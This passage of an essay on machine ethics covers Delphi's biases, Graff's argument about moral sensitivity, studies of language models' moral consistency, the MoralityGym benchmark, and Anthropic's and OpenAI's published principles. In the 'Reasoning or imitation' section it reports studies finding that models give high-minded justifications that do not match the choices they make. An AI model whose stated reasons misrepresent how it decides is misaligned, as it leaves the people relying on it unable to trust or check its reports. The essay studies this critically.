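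In 2025, Jiang and colleagues conceded that the workers had mostly been educated white Americans, and that Delphi's answers reflected the French custom of greeting with a kiss on the cheek but not the offence caused in India by eating with the left hand. To measure Delphi's prejudices, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, making 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the team replaced "have" with "should have", it rejected 0.2 per cent. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have come from treating the statements as descriptions of how the world is. After further training on questions that Delphi had got wrong in public, the figures fell to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. The team still concluded that Delphi was not ready to guide anyone's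 daily decisions.

### Graff's argument from a shared form of life

Joris Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht, gives a more general reason to distrust both written and learned rules. In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Graff (2024) asks only whether machines could reliably do the right thing, leaving aside whether they can be full moral agents. Reliably doing the right thing takes moral sensitivity, an uncodified skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how.

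Graff argues that fixed rules are too rigid because each has to refer to types of feature that can recur. Suppose a robot must decide whether to tell a patient's family that he has refused his medicine. The answer depends partly on whether they are overbearing or properly concerned, which people show through their tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other things. A rule that mentions "proper concern" needs further rules for recognising it, and those are no easier to write.

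A neural network can pick out features for itself, but may learn the wrong ones. Graff imagines a robot trained to stop a patient from buying food that contains gluten. It learns to react to anything that looks like bread, so when gluten-free bread reaches the shops, it stops him from buying that too. A child is less likely to make this mistake, because she shares what Wittgenstein called a form of life with her teachers. She looks where they point and cares about what they care about. When she does wrong, they explain why and ask how she would feel, whereas the network is given only the label "right" or "wrong".

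Graff accepts that a network might still do as well as a good person. But nobody could know this in advance, since any record of past successes is consistent with many different ways of behaving in future. With people, we also rely on the reasons they give and how they give them.

Language models learn from text in which people explain, scold, apologise and console, so they get far more than labels. Anyone can now ask a model to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view and get a relevant reply, though Graff wrote that we cannot ask this of a network. The models still don't live among us, and they have only a record of our form of life. Experiments could help determine whether that record is enough.

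### Noticing what matters

Most experiments have not tested moral sensitivity. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey presented at a 2026 conference. In 52, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference answer. Almost all used cases whose relevant facts somebody had already picked out, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. Guarini had also picked out the relevant fact for his network when he gave it the phrase "freedom from an imposed burden".

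*Discerning What Matters* (2025) removed some of this help and compared models with lay people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the lay people on the usual cases, but several did significantly worse than the lay people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

A larger test in July 2026 was more favourable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added various kinds of irrelevant information and asked again. It compared the two lists by converting each into numbers that represent its meaning. The irrelevant information often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed similar whichever kind was added. A model that behaved like Graff's robot, which fixed on whatever resembled bread, should have done worse.

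The method's great merit is that nobody has to decide the right verdict first. However, a model that overlooked the same fact both times would also pass, and two lists can be very similar in meaning even when one lacks the fact that settles the case. For example, the verdict on the resident who refused her tablet so that her neighbour could have it depends on one mistaken belief. A list that left out this belief but included "her wishes", "her health" and "the small danger" would look nearly complete.

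### The same quarrel told differently

A model with a settled moral view should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. The evidence on whether models do this is mixed, and the results depend on what the researchers changed.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) tested four models on 262 questions and paraphrases of them. In one question, an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat are out in the rain, and there is time to move only one under cover straight away. Paraphrasing this question did not make the models reliably more or less likely to put the dog first. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) studied choices about whom to treat first in an emergency, with the user stating a preference for one group in ten different wordings. Most patterns in the models' responses persisted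 across the wordings, and responses varied much more between models. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 chose the younger patient 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for Grok 4.1.

Changing who tells the story has a larger effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 quarrels from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Researchers made superficial edits to some versions and changed the narrator's point of view in others, then collected 129,156 judgements from four models. In 37.9 per cent of the quarrels, the verdict stayed the same after the superficial edits but changed with the point of view. In a care home, a model might judge the same refusal differently depending on whether the nurse or the resident described it.

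All four of those models are well behind the best current ones, so the figure may be lower today. Not every change is a fault, either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that people's verdicts also shift with how somebody frames an outcome and how close they are to those affected. But a nurse would want to know that the verdict depended on who narrated the story, and she can't learn that from one confident answer to one version of it.

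A consistent model can still be wrong, as it would be if it always moved the spaniel first, even when the dog was comfortable and the rain ruined the painting. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures the two separately. It tests consistency by changing the order of the options in 1,267 scenarios and checking whether the verdict stays the same. To test validity, the researchers checked whether models sided with whoever was telling the story in 1,391 requests for advice, and whether they found the right moral in 709 fables and in rewritten versions of them. They conclude that training models on their own moral arguments made them more decisive, but also easier to sway.

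Forcing a model to reason within one ethical framework can make it less accurate. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that kept to one framework on their own were right slightly more often, but that making models do so lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points. The researchers suggest that easy cases produce both steady reasoning and right answers, while hard cases require several frameworks at once. This modestly supports McDowell, because a single theory applied consistently matched people's verdicts less well than a looser mixture did.

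### Reasoning or imitation

Graff's other test of competence was whether somebody can give good reasons. Language models do this fluently, and people often rate their advice highly, but the reasons they give may not accurately reflect how they reach their verdicts.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment up to following universal principles. Most adults reason at the middle stages. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, regardless of model size or prompting. In some models, the stated reasons also did not match the choices. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", and suggest that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads to such reasoning. They note that they infer this from correlations.

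The high-minded language is weak evidence of imitation. Models learn from books and articles whose authors write that way, and a person who learned her principles from books could still mean them. The gap between the reasons a model gives and the choices it makes is much stronger evidence, because a reason that has no influence on a choice doesn't explain it. Yet hardly anyone has looked for this gap. Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers asked for justifications in 33 of the 69 studies and assessed the quality of the reasoning in 27, but never checked whether the justification had produced the verdict.

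These tests also draw on a narrow range of moral outlooks. According to the same survey, nearly all the theories behind them come from Western philosophy and psychology, with rare exceptions such as a study based on ancient Sanskrit tales. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) instead gives six models equivalent moral vignettes in several languages and asks them to rate how acceptable an action is from 1 to 5. Each model rated each ambiguous vignette 20 times, so the researchers could separate the effect of language from chance. A difference between languages would still be hard to interpret. If a model were more tolerant of a small bribe in one language, it might have learned how people cope with corrupt offices where that language is spoken, or only a stereotype about them, and researchers would have to ask the people who live there to find out which.

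These results count against part of Graff's argument. The prediction that learners will pick up the wrong features looks too pessimistic for models trained on language, at least when someone describes the case to them in words. The claim that nobody can know in advance how they will handle new cases has held up better. Graff also thought machines could not show the signs of understanding that we look for in people. Language models often show those signs, but they do so whether or not the reasons they give guide their choices, so the signs have lost much of their value as evidence.

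Graff also allows an exception for cases where people want impersonal decisions, such as sharing out scarce resources after a disaster, for which many countries already use checklists. But checklists can also do harm. The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms when they should have looked at each family. The exception suits written rules better than language models, because a model's verdict may depend on who describes the situation.

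### Agents that act over many steps

Giving a verdict is also easier than acting on one. Only 2 of the 69 studies in the survey put models in situations that changed as they acted. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer a benchmark for this, *MoralityGym*, but they tested reinforcement learners, not language models. It has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a robot tries to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals and other robots.

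The designers give each world a "morality chain", a list of norms ranked from most to least important. A robot's behaviour gets a mark between 0 and 1 for each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average:

score = the sum, over all norms, of (weight × mark) ÷ the sum of the weights

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is the total weight of all the norms below it plus 1, with that sum divided by 0.01 in the example. With two norms, the upper one therefore has a weight of (1 + 1) ÷ 0.01 = 200.

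In one world, five people will die if the robot does nothing, three if it switches the trolley to another track, and one if it pushes that person in front of the trolley. The norms are to avoid harming anyone by pushing and to minimise deaths. Working out the score for both rankings gives:

| | Not pushing ranked first | Fewest deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Switch the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
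| Push the person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The ranking determines which action is best, as it should. But when not pushing ranks first, a robot that lets five people die scores almost the same as one that saves two of them, and lowering the chance of a push by one percentage point is worth more than saving all five. Dargasz's simulated rescuer had a similar fault because it followed its ranking whatever the odds. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a dilemma between norms of equal force.

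A learner rewarded only for reaching its goal did very badly. In the standard trolley problem, where the aim was to minimise deaths, it scored 0.037, while a robot that moved at random scored 0.297. A learner that lost reward for each breach of the norms did best in every scenario. A method that puts a fixed limit on breaches usually came second, but in one scenario about self-sacrifice it scored 0.849, below the random robot's 0.955. The random robot presumably scored well there because it seldom managed to push anybody, so a high score can reflect incompetence.

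McDowell thought nobody could write a short and complete code for life in general. These robots had one for their small world, and most of them still failed to follow it. The benchmark measures whether a learner obeys a ranking that somebody else chose. It does not test moral sensitivity, because the program itself reports each morally relevant event.

### What the laboratories write down

Companies that make language models do write principles for them, and must decide how far to rely on rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, which is more than 20,000 words long, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It explains that people who write rules often fail to anticipate situations, and that training a model on a narrow rule may affect its behaviour more widely. For example, a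 model that learned always to recommend professional help when somebody talked about their feelings, even when this didn't help, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases in which mistakes would be very harmful, judgement may be unreliable, or people would have an incentive to argue the model out of its commitments. Its constitution has a short list of these "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone to make biological weapons capable of mass casualties. They forbid the model to do certain things but don't require it to prevent others from doing them, so it can satisfy all of them at once by refusing. Dargasz's two rules could conflict because one of them was a duty to rescue.

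The constitution also asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its own ethical judgement. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without anyone, including the model, knowing. This is very close to Graff's worry, and Anthropic responds by limiting the consequences if the model's judgement turns out to be bad.

OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. A few rules at the top hold whatever anyone asks. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from developers who build products with the model, then those from users, and finally defaults that any of these can change. OpenAI wants people to be able to adapt its models freely within safe limits, and this order makes the results easier to predict. It determines whose instruction prevails, but not what is right. The Model Spec also tells models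 not to enforce morality on their own initiative. They should present the various views fairly on most disputed questions, but state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

Even here, a model needs judgement to work out what an instruction was meant to achieve and apply it to situations its author didn't foresee. OpenAI helps by providing many worked examples of better and worse replies. McDowell thought people learn in roughly this way, from a few cases and some discussion of them. Neither company has produced, or claims to have produced, a code that anybody could apply mechanically. Both use rules to set limits on the use of a skill that they have not been able to write down.

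### What an opaque judge can teach

Suppose a language model agreed with a care home's most experienced nurses in about 98 of every 100 decisions on whether a refusal should stand. It would be a useful assistant, provided somebody took responsibility for its mistakes. But a philosopher who wanted to know when a refusal should stand would learn only that the nurses' verdicts follow some pattern, not what the pattern is. The ethicist who used GenEth learned more from a handful of driving cases, because the program required her to name the feature that separated a reckless driver from one rushing to hospital.

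Researchers could recover some of this by building a model whose reasoning people can inspect. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a hybrid version of Delphi. The program breaks a description such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, produces paraphrases, and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from the ten rules of Bernard Gert, the philosopher whose theory Gips had found reasonable but hard to implement. It then links contradictory verdicts in a graph and looks for the answer that best resolves the contradictions. Anyone can trace the result back through the graph. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult questions and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones.

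That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of being able to see where an answer came from. But the hybrid leaves out Gert's test for when an exception is justified. Instead, it chooses between contradictory verdicts, most of which still come from Delphi's uninterpretable weights.

The alternative is to test the reasons a model gives. If it accepts a resident's refusal "because the danger is slight", a researcher can describe the same refusal with a grave danger and see whether the verdict changes. She can then restore the slight danger and make the resident rude instead of polite. If the verdict changes with the danger but not with the manners, the stated reason has passed the test. If it changes with the manners instead, the stated reason didn't determine the verdict, and the home has found a prejudice that may well have come from people.

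A principle that survived many such tests would be worth having, because the nurses could dispute it and a logician could check it for contradictions. However, it would cover only the features researchers had thought to vary. For example, a researcher has to suspect that manners matter before she can test whether they do.
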